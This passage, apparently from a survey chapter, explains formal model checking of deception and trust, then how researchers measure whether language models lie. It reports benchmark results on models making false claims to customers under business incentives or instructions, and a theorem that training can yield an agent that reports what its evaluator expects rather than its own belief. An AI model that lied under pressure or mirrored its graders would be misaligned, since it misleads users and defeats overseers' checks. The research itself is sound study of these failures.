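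The last two rows differ because Alice underestimates how likely an investor is to share. She puts the probability at 3/4, but an investor in Bob's position is certain to share. Her belief depends on her own estimate, while her disposition trust depends on the intentions Bob could actually have, so she trusts him more than she believes he will share. Huang and colleagues recognise that it may be unrealistic for Alice's trust to depend on intentions she cannot observe. They suggest an alternative definition based on her own estimates, which would make her disposition trust 3/8, the same as her belief.

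They also define two kinds of dependence. Alice strongly depends on Bob for an outcome if Bob's choice of intention can move the outcome's probability across a given bound. Here she thinks sharing has a probability below 1/2, but Bob could make it certain, so she strongly depends on him for a probability of at least 1/2. She weakly depends on him if she expects more from the intentions he is likely to adopt than from the best one she could adopt. Neither kind of dependence implies that Bob is trustworthy. For example, a victim of fraud may strongly depend on the fraudster.

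Beliefs and trust in PRTL* depend on the whole history of a run, which can grow without limit. This expressive power makes model checking PRTL* undecidable, even for formulas about the beliefs of one agent, so no algorithm can handle every case. Huang and colleagues prove this result and identify three decidable fragments.

| Fragment | Main restrictions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | no "always" or "until"; limited nesting of beliefs | PSPACE-hard |
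| PRTL*₁ | beliefs and trust of one agent only; no conditions on adopting goals or intentions | PSPACE-complete |
| PQRTL*₁ | only formulas of one pattern (below) | polynomial time |

A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Formulas in the third fragment have the form "whenever ψ is true, A will, with the required probability, eventually be certain of ψ" or "whenever ψ is true, A will, with the required probability, eventually have full trust in B about ψ".

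These restrictions exclude much of what is needed to check for deception. BPRTL* formulas cover only a fixed number of future steps, so they cannot express that an agent is always honest. PRTL*₁ excludes the rule that Bob shares only if he thinks Alice is active, so it also excludes the inspector who waits until she is trusted.

### Is the trust deserved?

In the pump model, AG B_O(say_I s → B_I s) means that the owner always trusts the inspector to be sincere when she says "sound". The formula is true for all four inspectors checked earlier, including the one who says "sound" whatever she reads. The modeller built this trust into the owner's assumptions, so the check only confirms that it is there.

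To test whether he is right to trust her, one has to compare his belief with her behaviour:

AG(B_O(say_I φ → B_I φ) → (say_I φ → B_I φ)).

Wherever the owner believes that the inspector is sincere about φ, she must be sincere about it. For the inspector who may send either message, this fails in w2, w3, w6 and w7, the four lies. A parallel formula tests his belief in her competence:

AG(B_O(B_I φ → φ) → (B_I φ → φ)).

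This fails wherever the gauge is wrong, even if the inspector is honest. Checking the two separately shows whether the owner should worry about the inspector or her gauge.

In TCTL, let l mean "the inspector has sent a message that does not match her reading". The corresponding check is

AG(T(O, I, h) → AG ¬l).

If the owner trusts her to report honestly, she must not be able to lie afterwards. The owner who dislikes bad news fails this check because at the start, when the pump is sound and the reading is correct, he trusts her but she can still lie by saying "faulty".

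For PRTL*, write DT_AB(ψ) for A's disposition trust in B about ψ, P(ψ) for the probability of ψ, and Poss_B for "whichever of its possible intentions B adopts". The check is

AG(DT_AB(ψ) ≥ q → Poss_B(P(ψ) ≥ q)).

With q = 1/2 and ψ = "Bob shares next", the formula fails when Bob is an opportunist, because Alice's trust is 1/2 but Bob is certain to keep the money. Huang and colleagues prove that the formula's two sides are equivalent for an agent who can observe the whole state, so in their logic misplaced trust is always due to something the truster cannot see.

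All these formulas are true if nobody ever trusts anybody, so one should check separately that trust occurs. They also require less than honesty, because the inspector can lie to the owner whenever he doesn't trust her and still satisfy the first formula. If he always trusts her, that formula amounts to the honesty formula.

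## When the check is too large or cannot be automated

One inspection has eight final worlds, which a computer can list immediately. If a company runs n independent inspections, each with its own pump, gauge, inspector and owner, there are 8^n final worlds, because any outcome of one inspection can occur with any outcome of the others.

| Inspections | Final worlds | Worlds one inspector considers possible | Memory to mark each world true or false |
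|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 byte |
| 5 | 32,768 | 8,192 | 4 kilobytes |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 268,435,456 | 134 megabytes |
| 20 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | about 2.9 × 10^17 | 144 petabytes |

The number of links grows even faster. With ten inspections, one inspector's relation has about 2.9 × 10^17 links. A program can avoid listing them by grouping the worlds that share a local state, but it still has to handle the worlds themselves. Miedema and Gattinger (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles*, observe that the models in which agents know little tend to be the largest. This is a problem for checking deception, because deception requires some agent to be ignorant or mistaken.

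Checking one of these inspections would be enough because they don't affect one another. This no longer works if inspectors share a gauge or owners compare messages.

### How hard the check is

How much computation the check needs depends on whether the input is a full list of states or a compact description, such as an ISPL file. For properties that combine time and knowledge, a full list makes the check easy in theory. *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015) gives a polynomial-time procedure for a logic that includes this combination, but notes that even a running time linear in the model's size causes severe difficulties in practice. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) analyses compact descriptions for dynamic epistemic logic (DEL). *On the Computational Complexity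 of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) examines which restrictions on DEL's action models make the check easier. For strategic ability, *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) reviews the known complexity results and develops ways to work around them.

| What the formula is about | Input | Complexity | In words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
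| Time and knowledge | list of states | P | time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size | Lomuscio and Michaliszyn |
| Time and knowledge | compact program | PSPACE (expected) | a moderate amount of memory is enough, but the time may be exponential | Lomuscio and Michaliszyn |
| Knowledge, with or without announcements or action models | variables and a Boolean formula | PSPACE-complete | as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory | Behnke and colleagues |
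| Knowledge after public announcements | list of worlds | P | as in the first row | Behnke and colleagues |
| Knowledge after action models, two or more agents, S5 | list of worlds | PSPACE-complete | as in the third row | de Haan and van de Pol |
| Strategic ability with imperfect information and no memory of the past | list of states | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial time, if a helper instantly answers whether a propositional formula can be true | Kurpiewski |
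| Strategic ability with imperfect information and perfect recall | list of states | undecidable | no algorithm answers every case | Lomuscio and Michaliszyn |

Checking nested knowledge on a compact input takes a lot of computation because each knowledge operator requires a search. K_1 ¬K_2 ¬φ means that for every world agent 1 considers possible, there is a world agent 2 considers possible from it where φ is true. Each further level adds another "for every" or "there is". Behnke and colleagues prove hardness by translating questions of the form "for every setting of these true/false variables, is there a setting of those that makes φ true?" into knowledge formulas, where each agent sees every variable except those in one group. An ISPL file can describe such agents, so the hardness result also applies to ISPL input.

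A program can store a mark for every world, as in the first table, or save memory by recomputing the marks. With ten inspections, recomputing what one inspector knows about her owner's knowledge could take about 1.4 × 10^17 visits to worlds. But the hardness proof relies on formulas with any number of levels of nesting, and most checks for deception are nested far less deeply than the worst case. Honesty requires only one level, and "the inspector believes that the owner believes her" requires two.

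Action models take a lot of computation for a different reason. A public announcement can only delete worlds, but an action model with two events can double their number, and applying ten such models in a row can multiply it by 1,024. The lie in the two-world example did not add worlds because neither world met both events' preconditions.

De Haan and van de Pol show that the check is in P for a single agent if each update specifies one actual event and changes no facts. With two agents and three basic facts, it is PSPACE-hard even without lies, when every event is a "semi-private announcement". In such an event, some agents learn which of two statements is true and the others see only that they have learned it, as when an inspector reads her gauge in front of the owner with the dial turned away from him.

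Strategic ability is hard to check because there can be so many strategies. An inspector with one gauge and two possible messages has four memoryless strategies. With ten gauges, she can see 1,024 combinations of readings, which gives her 2^1024 strategies, a number with 309 digits. If she saw the whole state, a program could work backwards from the goal and choose a message for each state separately. This method doesn't work when she sees only the gauges, because her strategy has to be uniform, meaning that she sends the same message in all states with the same readings.

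Memory multiplies the local states. If the inspector remembers every daily reading, then after 30 days she can be in any of 2^30 local states, over a billion, and nothing limits the number of days. A strategy must then specify an action for each of infinitely many histories. No general method solves this undecidable case or that of the trust logic PRTL*, although MCK can still check what a single agent with perfect recall knows.

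### How far to rely on each answer

Four methods make larger checks possible. The table shows when one can rely on "true" and "false" for the formula being checked.

| Method | What it changes | "True" | "False" | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic representation | stores sets of states, not single states | reliable | reliable | runs out of memory or time |
| Bounded search | looks only at runs up to a chosen length | not reliable unless those runs reach every state | reliable for the honesty formula | finds nothing |
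| Three-valued abstraction | merges similar states | reliable | reliable | "unknown" |
| Lower and upper approximation | replaces the formula with a stricter and a looser one | reliable if the stricter one is true | reliable if the looser one is false | open |

For a strategic formula such as "the inspector can mislead the owner", "true" is the bad news.

### Symbolic representation

MCMAS uses decision diagrams for models that change over time, and SMCDEL uses them for dynamic epistemic logic. SMCDEL's input, a knowledge structure, consists of a list of variables, a Boolean "state law" that determines which combinations of values can occur, and a list of the variables each agent sees. For the pump, the variables are s, g and m. The inspector sees g and m, and the owner sees only m. For ten inspections, the input lists 30 variables instead of about a billion worlds.

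The program then replaces each knowledge operator with a Boolean calculation. To evaluate K_i φ, it tries both values of every variable that i cannot see, and requires φ to be true whenever the state law is. Suppose the inspector always passes on the reading, so that the state law is m ↔ g. For K_O g, the program evaluates

(m ↔ g) → g

for both values of g (s makes no difference). If g is true, the formula is true. If g is false, it reduces to m. Both results have to hold, so K_O g is equivalent to m, and the owner knows that the gauge reads sound exactly when he hears "sound".

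To allow for false beliefs, a belief structure instead gives each agent a formula that relates the actual world to the worlds the agent considers possible, whose variables have primes. The formula for an inspector who trusts her gauge is

(g ↔ g′) ∧ (m ↔ m′) ∧ (s′ ↔ g′).

She considers only worlds with the same reading and message as the actual one, and in these the pump is as the gauge shows.

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. Suppose someone announces that at least one inspector has read "sound" and said "sound":

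(g₁ ∧ m₁) ∨ … ∨ (gₙ ∧ mₙ).

If the diagram tests all the readings before any of the messages, it needs 2^(n+1) nodes, or 2,048 for ten inspections. If it tests each reading together with its message, it needs only 20 branching points. Behnke and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that SMCDEL's method may need exponential memory. Their own algorithm needs only polynomial memory, but it may take exponential time because it goes through the worlds one at a time.

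Behnke and colleagues also compare diagrams with "mental programs", which describe an agent's uncertainty as a series of changes to variables. The inspector's program is "set s to true or false". An agent who sees more has a shorter program but a longer Boolean formula. Any translation from programs to diagrams makes some inputs exponentially larger, and they conjecture that the same is true in the opposite direction. Their results suggest describing a system directly in the compact form the checker will use, without listing its worlds first.

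This comparison is theoretical and includes no timings. Behnke and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which symbolic structures outperformed ordinary Kripke models, and they plan to benchmark all the methods. Miedema and Gattinger measured memory, not time, on three puzzles, including the dining cryptographers. Ordinary diagrams leave out variables that make no difference, while the variant they tested can leave out variables that must be false. They found that the right variant can reduce memory use significantly.

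### Bounded search

A bounded search looks for a counterexample among runs of at most k steps, often by translating the question into propositional logic for a satisfiability (SAT) solver. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn list translation into SAT among the main approaches to checking multi-agent systems.

If an inspector sends one report per step and first lies in her 31st report, a search has to cover 31 steps to find the lie. A search of k steps that finds no lie proves that she is honest only if k steps are enough to reach every state. In the original pump model, one step is enough.

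Formulas about belief need extra care. The search only has to find one reachable state that looks the same to the inspector, in which the gauge is right and her message is false, to show that she doesn't believe the message. Finding more states can't change this result.

To show that the owner believes the message, however, the search has to cover every state he considers possible, including any that take more than k steps to reach. If it stops too early, it may miss a state that gives him reason to doubt the message and wrongly report that he believes the lie. A bounded search can therefore show that the honesty formula fails, but a reported failure of "no lie succeeds" is reliable only if the search has covered all the states that look the same to the agents.

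### Three-valued abstraction

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn reduce the model by merging states that agree on the facts in the formula and on the actions available to the agents. They also merge the actions of agents that the formula does not mention. A fact is true in a merged state if it is true in all the original states, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise unknown. They prove that if the formula is true or false in the reduced model, it has the same value in the full model. If the result is unknown, their procedure splits the merged states that caused it and repeats the check.

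Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's example is a sender who transmits 32 bits over an unreliable channel, which gives about 10^19 states. Four merged states were enough to check whether the sender and the channel can get the receiver to know a particular bit. Checking delivery of the whole message first gave "unknown" and needed a finer model. They worked through these cases by hand, so the results don't show how fast a program would be. The strategic operators in their logic are also weaker than usual. For anything beyond the next step, "true" means only that the agents may be able to bring something about, so it would not establish that an inspector can carry out a deception.

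Merging can make an agent appear to confuse states that it can tell apart. The three-valued logic therefore counts K_i φ as false only where φ itself is false. If φ is true but the agent seems unable to rule out ¬φ, the result is "unknown".

Applying this rule by hand to the pump model, without merging anything, shows its effect. The inspector who may send either message still fails the honesty check, because she can lie in w7, where the result is definitely "false". The same lie in w3 comes out "unknown", because there the gauge is wrong and the pump is sound.

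The honest inspector with a fallible gauge passes the "no lie succeeds" check in ordinary logic, but the three-valued logic returns "unknown". This is because in w5, where the gauge has missed a fault, the three-valued logic cannot rule out that she believes the pump is faulty. No refinement will help, since there are no merged states to split.

### Approximating what a deceiver can do

Kurpiewski replaces a hard question about strategic ability with two easier ones. The upper approximation is the earlier test of whether the agent could succeed if it saw the whole state. The lower approximation builds a strategy backwards from states where the agent knows it has reached its goal. At each stage, the chosen actions must work from every state that looks the same to the agent. If this produces a strategy, the agent has the ability. For one agent, both calculations take time proportional to the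 model's size times the formula's length.

Applied by hand to the inspector who may send either message, the approximations settle one of the two questions about misleading the owner.

| Can she give him a false belief about… | Lower | Upper | Conclusion | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gauge reading? | true | true | yes | yes |
| the pump? | false | true | open | no |

The second question stays open because the upper approximation leaves out the fact that she cannot see the pump. If her protocol allows only honest reports, the upper approximation is false for both questions, which proves that she has no strategy for misleading him about either.

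Kurpiewski's largest cases test whether the declarer has a winning strategy at the end of a bridge game. The times below include building the model.

| Case | States | Share of cases decided | Time | Exact check with MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 2 cards per player | 346 | 100% | under 1 second | 2.42 hours (one deal) |
| Bridge, 5 cards per player | 15,190,971 | 100% | 139 seconds | timed out |
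| Bridge, 6 cards per player, one hand-picked deal | 70,094,091 | decided | 75 minutes | timed out |
| Absent-minded declarer, 3 cards per player | 52,843 | 80% | 24 seconds | timed out |
| Drone, smaller map | 330 | 0% | 0.1 seconds | not reported |
| Drone, larger map | 10,648 | 0% | 5 seconds | not reported |

The program ran out of memory while building the model for random deals of six cards. The drone results show that, in practice, this method can fail to decide even a small model. The lower approximation succeeds only if the agent has a strategy that it would still recognise as winning at every later stage. It misses a good plan if the agent forgets something it could have inferred from having followed the plan so far. A "false" from the lower approximation is therefore not evidence that an agent cannot deceive.

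Merging states can extend these methods further. In the hand-picked six-card deal, treating the low cards as interchangeable reduced the model to 6.9 million states and cut the checking time, excluding model building, from 745 seconds to 20. The result was still conclusive. Ignoring one more rank reduced the model to 1.4 million states, but the check was then inconclusive.

When the approximations leave a question open, Kurpiewski recommends searching for a strategy directly. On the smaller drone map, his search program found a winning strategy in 90% of cases, but on the larger one it ran out of time. Finding a strategy proves that the agent has the ability and shows how the agent would use it, while a timeout leaves it unknown whether a strategy exists.

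## Establishing what a language model believes

The checks described so far start from a formal model in which B_i φ is true or false in every state. For an AgentSpeak agent, the modeller can look up φ in the belief base. A language model has no belief base, only learned weights, the text of the conversation, and activations (the numbers it computes while processing that text), none of which are labelled as beliefs. Wooldridge's conformance problem is therefore harder for language models.

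Researchers have tried three substitutes for a belief base. They record what the language model answers when it has no reason to lie, test whether its answers agree with one another, or use another program to read its activations.

### Answers given without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a language model says under pressure with what it says in a neutral conversation. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition (such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%"), the correct answer, a pressure prompt that gives the language model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the same proposition. An example counts as a lie if the language model's statement under pressure differs from its neutral answer. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the correct one.

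This gives the two-part lying formula, say_i φ ∧ B_i ¬φ, a truth value for a language model. Ren and colleagues also regard an intention to be believed as part of lying, but they build it into the scenarios, for example by requesting a press statement, rather than testing for it. A second language model extracts the statement S and the belief B from the replies. The automated result matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, so a gap of one or two percentage points between language models means little.

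| Language model | Examples in which it lies |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

Across 27 language models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). But some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, since a language model that knows too little to give a stable neutral answer cannot be scored as lying.

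The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases where the language model has no stable belief. No language model in the results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73 points came from evasion or missing beliefs. MASK therefore tests AG ¬(say_i φ ∧ B_i ¬φ), which is weaker than the honesty formula. The inspector who never reads her gauge would satisfy it whatever she reported, because she has no belief to contradict. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *The MASK Benchmark*, adds that the scoring treats lies of omission as evasion, although they also manipulate what the user believes.

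Some later language models score much higher. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) scores 95.3% and Mistral Medium 3 scores 42.6%. Scale AI's *MASK* page already listed both scores in September 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores may overstate the newer models' honesty, because the pressure prompts were written to make older models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 lie.

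A more basic difficulty is that the neutral question and the pressure prompt put the language model in different states. In an interpreted system, an agent's beliefs depend on its local state, and for a language model the obvious local state is the text it has received. Checking the honesty formula requires the value of B_i φ in the state where the agent speaks, but elicitation gives its value in a fresh conversation. Ren and colleagues reduce the risk by excluding prompts that claim new evidence, since such claims could legitimately change a belief. They still have to assume that the belief is the same in both states, which may not hold if the model takes the pressure prompt as a cue to play a role.

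### Verifying what an agent knows before it speaks

KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), narrows this gap by giving the agent the relevant facts. The agent handles customer-service cases, each with a written policy and a customer record. In one case, the company owes a customer a refund to her card but would rather keep the money. The customer is entitled to the request in 64 of the 112 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48.

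Before the conversation, the agent sees the policy and the record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. It then talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns and can look up the policy and record again. The conversation takes place in three settings: with no conflicting incentive, with a private business objective that never mentions lying, and with an explicit instruction to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. The agent's deception rate includes only cases where the customer is entitled and the agent answered the neutral question correctly.

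GPT-5.1 acts as the judge and counts a lie only if it can quote the false claim from the conversation. Its verdicts matched human labels 92.8% of the time. The table shows five of the 18 language models. The last two columns are for customers who start with little trust in the agent.

| Language model | Correct on entitled cases beforehand | False claims, no incentive | False claims, incentive only | False claims, instructed |
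|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0.5% | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.6% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 85.9% |

Averaged over all 18, agents made false claims in about a quarter of cases with the incentive alone and in about 69% when instructed. The same agents rarely said anything false without an incentive, so ignorance cannot explain most of the false statements they made once they had a reason to deny the claim.

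However, the preliminary question establishes only that the agent believes the customer is entitled to the remedy. An agent can admit this and still invent a fee or a deadline, and nobody has tested what it believes about those. Among the fifteen language models with saved conversations, a third of the lies told under the incentive alone came from conversations in which the agent mentioned the customer's entitlement. Excluding the lies in those conversations lowers the deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. The agent also answers the preliminary question only once per case, and because it is a yes-or-no question, an agent that guesses will be right half the time.

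### Agreement between answers

MASK repeats questions to filter out guesses. For a yes-or-no proposition, according to Scale Labs, a tester asks the language model a direct question three times, such as "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?" If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions once each. MASK counts the model as having a belief only if all its answers are consistent.

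This measures how stable an answer is, which is some evidence that it reflects more than chance. It does not show that the answer is sincere, because a program that always gives the answer its trainers wanted will also be consistent. Two related questions cover very few of the consequences a belief might have, and for numerical propositions Ren and colleagues use only the repeated question. For a further 27% of the private examples they elicit no belief, because the pressure prompt supplies the facts and they assume that the language model believes them.

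Evasion and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25 to 35% of results, depending on the language model. Scale Labs does not separate the two, so the combined figure is an upper limit on how often a language model fails the consistency test.

Agreement can also depend on wording. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight language models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" They used 1,000 statements for X, half of them false, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when X was false. In the five largest models, accuracy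 on false statements was at least 73% at every level of confidence the user stated below 100%, but dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

Nguyen and Salim trace the errors to the language model answering whether X is true instead of the question it was asked. When the model checked the facts in its written reasoning, it answered correctly for 25% of false statements, compared with 76% when it did not. For four expressions of belief, including "think" and "suppose", accuracy on false statements was 48% with the plain prompt, rose to 81% with an instruction not to check facts, and fell to 37% with an instruction to check them.

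These experiments test whether the language model M believes that the user U believes X (B_M B_U X), and do not directly test whether M believes X. The results are still a problem for checking deception, because the definition of a half-truth depends on what the speaker thinks the hearer believes. They are only indirect evidence about a language model's beliefs about facts, but they are a reason to vary the wording of a neutral question as well as repeat it.

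### Reading the activations

A probe is a program that predicts some property of a statement, such as whether it is true, from a language model's activations. It could in principle indicate whether B_i φ holds in the state where the agent speaks, without a second conversation. According to *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, earlier work found that activations carry information about the truth even when the output contradicts it.

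A probe measures whether someone can decode the information from the language model, but the model may not use that information. Training a probe also requires labelled examples. If the labels mark which statements are true, the probe may learn to detect truth, or what people generally hold to be true, instead of what the model believes. If the labels mark what the model believes, they have to come from one of the other two methods and will include that method's errors.

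*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* includes a small experiment with a related method, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations midway through the computation into the words they favour. For 16 short eligibility cases, the experiment measured how far the activations favoured "yes" over "no" on whether the customer was eligible. Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B each received the cases once with an honest framing and once with an instruction to deny eligibility. The readings were similar under both framings at the customer's question, but at the first word of the reply they favoured "yes" less when the model had been told to deny eligibility.

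Taking the last reading as the agent's belief would make the agent seem less convinced of the entitlement just as it was about to deny it, so a lie would start to look like a mistake. The inspector who stores sound(pump) immediately before saying it is a similar case. The reading at the question looks more promising, at least for Qwen3.5-27B, whose activations at that point distinguished entitled customers from others. Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable pattern. The paper warns against treating the readings as direct measures of belief or intention, and a stronger claim would be hard to support with two language models and 16 cases.

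Changing the activations gives better evidence about what information a language model uses. Ren and colleagues report that such interventions partly improved honesty on MASK. Nguyen and Salim reduced the answer's attention to the statement X, which raised the share of users' false beliefs that Llama 3.1 8B recognised from 59% to 71%. The model remained almost as good at judging whether X was true. The other nine language models improved little or not at all, so a method that works on one model may have to be adapted for another.

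### Training an agent to report its beliefs

If an agent's beliefs are hard to read from outside, developers might train the agent to report them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this can work when the questions concern facts the developers cannot observe. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs like those in the causal games discussed earlier. One diagram describes the real environment, and another describes the environment as the agent represents it.

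Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y, such as the condition of the pump. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, given the agent's observations o,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own diagram. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess. An inspector who thinks the pump is 60% likely to be sound is honest if she says "sound". In a Kripke model she would consider both kinds of world possible, believe neither s nor ¬s, and be bullshitting.

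An honest agent can say something false because its evidence is misleading, as with the inspector's faulty gauge, or because its picture of the world is wrong. For example, a football referee may wrongly believe that his linesmen, who are always right, take bribes. If he therefore overrules one of their correct calls, his own call is honest but false.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies coincide when two requirements are met. The agent's observations must determine the value of Y with certainty, and the agent must be capable enough that its expected reward stays close to the maximum however conditions change. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that such an agent's diagram must be close to the real one. The agent then assigns the true answer a probability above one half, so that answer is its best guess. The result covers almost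 all environments in which the agent makes one decision, its answer affects its reward only directly, and the best policy depends on the conditions. An inspector with a fallible gauge fails the first requirement because her reading doesn't determine the pump's condition with certainty, which is also why she never knows that condition.

This suggests training agents with rewards for true answers, but the impossibility theorem applies to such training. Suppose the owner grades the inspector's program by comparing its reports with his own instrument, and the instrument is right about every pump used in training. One program reports its best guess about the pump, and another reports its best guess about what the owner's instrument will show. During training, they send the same messages and earn the same reward. When they later inspect a pump with a crack that both can detect but the instrument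 misses, the first reports "faulty" and the second reports "sound".

Friedl and colleagues call the second program an evaluation simulator. Their theorem has three assumptions:

1. The reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is never wrong during training but is wrong under some other conditions.
3. The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

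Under these assumptions, training may produce the simulator. A companion theorem shows that if the agent can learn to predict mistakes the evaluator makes during training, then every optimal agent reproduces those mistakes and is therefore dishonest.

"Impossibility" in the title means that honesty cannot be guaranteed. The main theorem does not establish how likely training with perfect feedback is to produce the simulator, or how often the simulator would differ from an honest agent. The third assumption is the easiest to dispute, because a real training method may favour one program over another, for instance if reporting one's own estimate takes less computation than predicting someone else's. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on the agent's internal workings, which the theorem does not cover. Other simplifications make the problem easier than it is in practice, above all the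 assumption that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

The simulator would also pass MASK if it gave the same answers under pressure. It says the cracked pump is "sound" every time someone asks neutrally, so MASK would record a matching statement under pressure as a sincere but mistaken belief.

### Whether there is a belief to find

These checks presuppose that a language model has beliefs. Ren and colleagues think there is growing evidence that it does in some meaningful sense. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris if they want to reach the capital. Ren and colleagues define a model's beliefs by its consistent answers and leave open whether these are beliefs in the human sense.

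Philosophers mostly treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition, but disagree about what having that attitude involves. Representationalists look for an internal representation, while dispositionalists look at how the believer tends to behave. Friedl and colleagues cite Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022) for the warning that ascribing beliefs to AI risks anthropomorphism. They also cite Herrmann and Levinstein's later *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), both for the point that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret and for the point that many theories of belief would still allow some of these systems to have beliefs. Friedl and colleagues themselves represent an agent's beliefs as a causal diagram, on the grounds that an agent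 which does well under many conditions must in some way represent its environment. They make no claim about minds or consciousness.

The choice of theory affects what counts as a lie. A language model might say φ in a neutral conversation and ¬φ under pressure. A representationalist can call the second statement a lie if the model still represents φ while making it, which only evidence from activations could show. For a dispositionalist, both statements are part of the behaviour that determines what the model believes. The second is a lie if the rest of that behaviour fits φ, for example if the model acts on φ in private. Otherwise, the model may have no settled belief to contradict.

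### What B_i assumes

An operator that obeys KD45 requires more than a stable answer to one question. The table sets its requirements against the evidence.

| Requirement | Meaning for a language model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs depend only on the local state | The same text always gives the same belief | Fails for single answers, which can vary when a tester repeats a question |
| Consistency (axiom D) | It never believes both φ and ¬φ | Fails for raw answers; MASK's "beliefs" satisfy it because the test discards conflicting answers |
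| Closure under inference (axiom K) | It believes whatever follows from its beliefs | Fails in some KnownLieBench cases |
| Introspection (axioms 4 and 5) | It knows what it believes and what it does not | Little tested; Ren and colleagues report that language models acknowledge their lies when questioned |

The evidence on closure comes from KnownLieBench's preliminary question, which asks whether a customer is entitled. The answer follows from the policy and the record, both of which the agent has just read. Depending on the language model, agents still answered wrongly in up to 11% of cases where the customer was entitled and 2 to 13% of cases where the customer was not. Some of these agents may have misread the text rather than failed to draw the conclusion. MASK cannot measure how often closure fails, because it tests only two related questions and discards the belief if the answers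 do not fit.

Closure fails even for an ideal reasoner under Friedl and colleagues' definition of an honest answer. Suppose an inspector thinks that each of two independent pumps is 70% likely to work. Her best guess about each pump is that it works, but the probability that both work is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so her best guess about the pair is that they do not both work. She can honestly say that the first works, that the second works, and that they do not both work.

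A modeller can restore consistency by ignoring unstable answers, but has to test closure one conclusion at a time. The earlier derivation of trust used axiom K to get from three beliefs (she said it, she is sincere, she is competent) to the owner's belief that the pump is sound. If the owner is a language model, evidence for those three beliefs does not establish the fourth, so the modeller has to elicit B_O s separately.

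## Checking a system that contains a language model

A formal check of honesty needs an exact value for B_i φ, and nobody can yet reliably obtain one for a language model. But a deployed agent also contains ordinary code, which runs the tools the language model calls, keeps the log and delivers the agent's messages. This code has explicit variables and fixed rules, so a model checker can examine it even though the language model is too complicated to model.

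### A component that may output anything

The usual technique is to represent the language model as an agent that may take any action in any state, like the inspector who may send either message whatever she reads. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys formal methods for agents built on language models and gives AgentVerify as an example. AgentVerify treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices inside a finite-state machine, then checks rules about memory, tool use and human approval.

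A rule that holds for such a component holds for any language model put in its place, including a later version or one trained to deceive. Verifying the network directly is much harder. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result about a restricted form of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Even deciding whether a transformer of this restricted form accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

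The modeller has to replace free text with a short list of typed messages, such as "test passed" and "test failed", because free text allows far too many actions. Dantas and colleagues point out that a language model chooses from about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at every step.

A real language model will do only some of the things its stand-in can do, so the real system has fewer reachable states than the formal model. Knowledge depends on which states are reachable, so only some results carry over to the real system.

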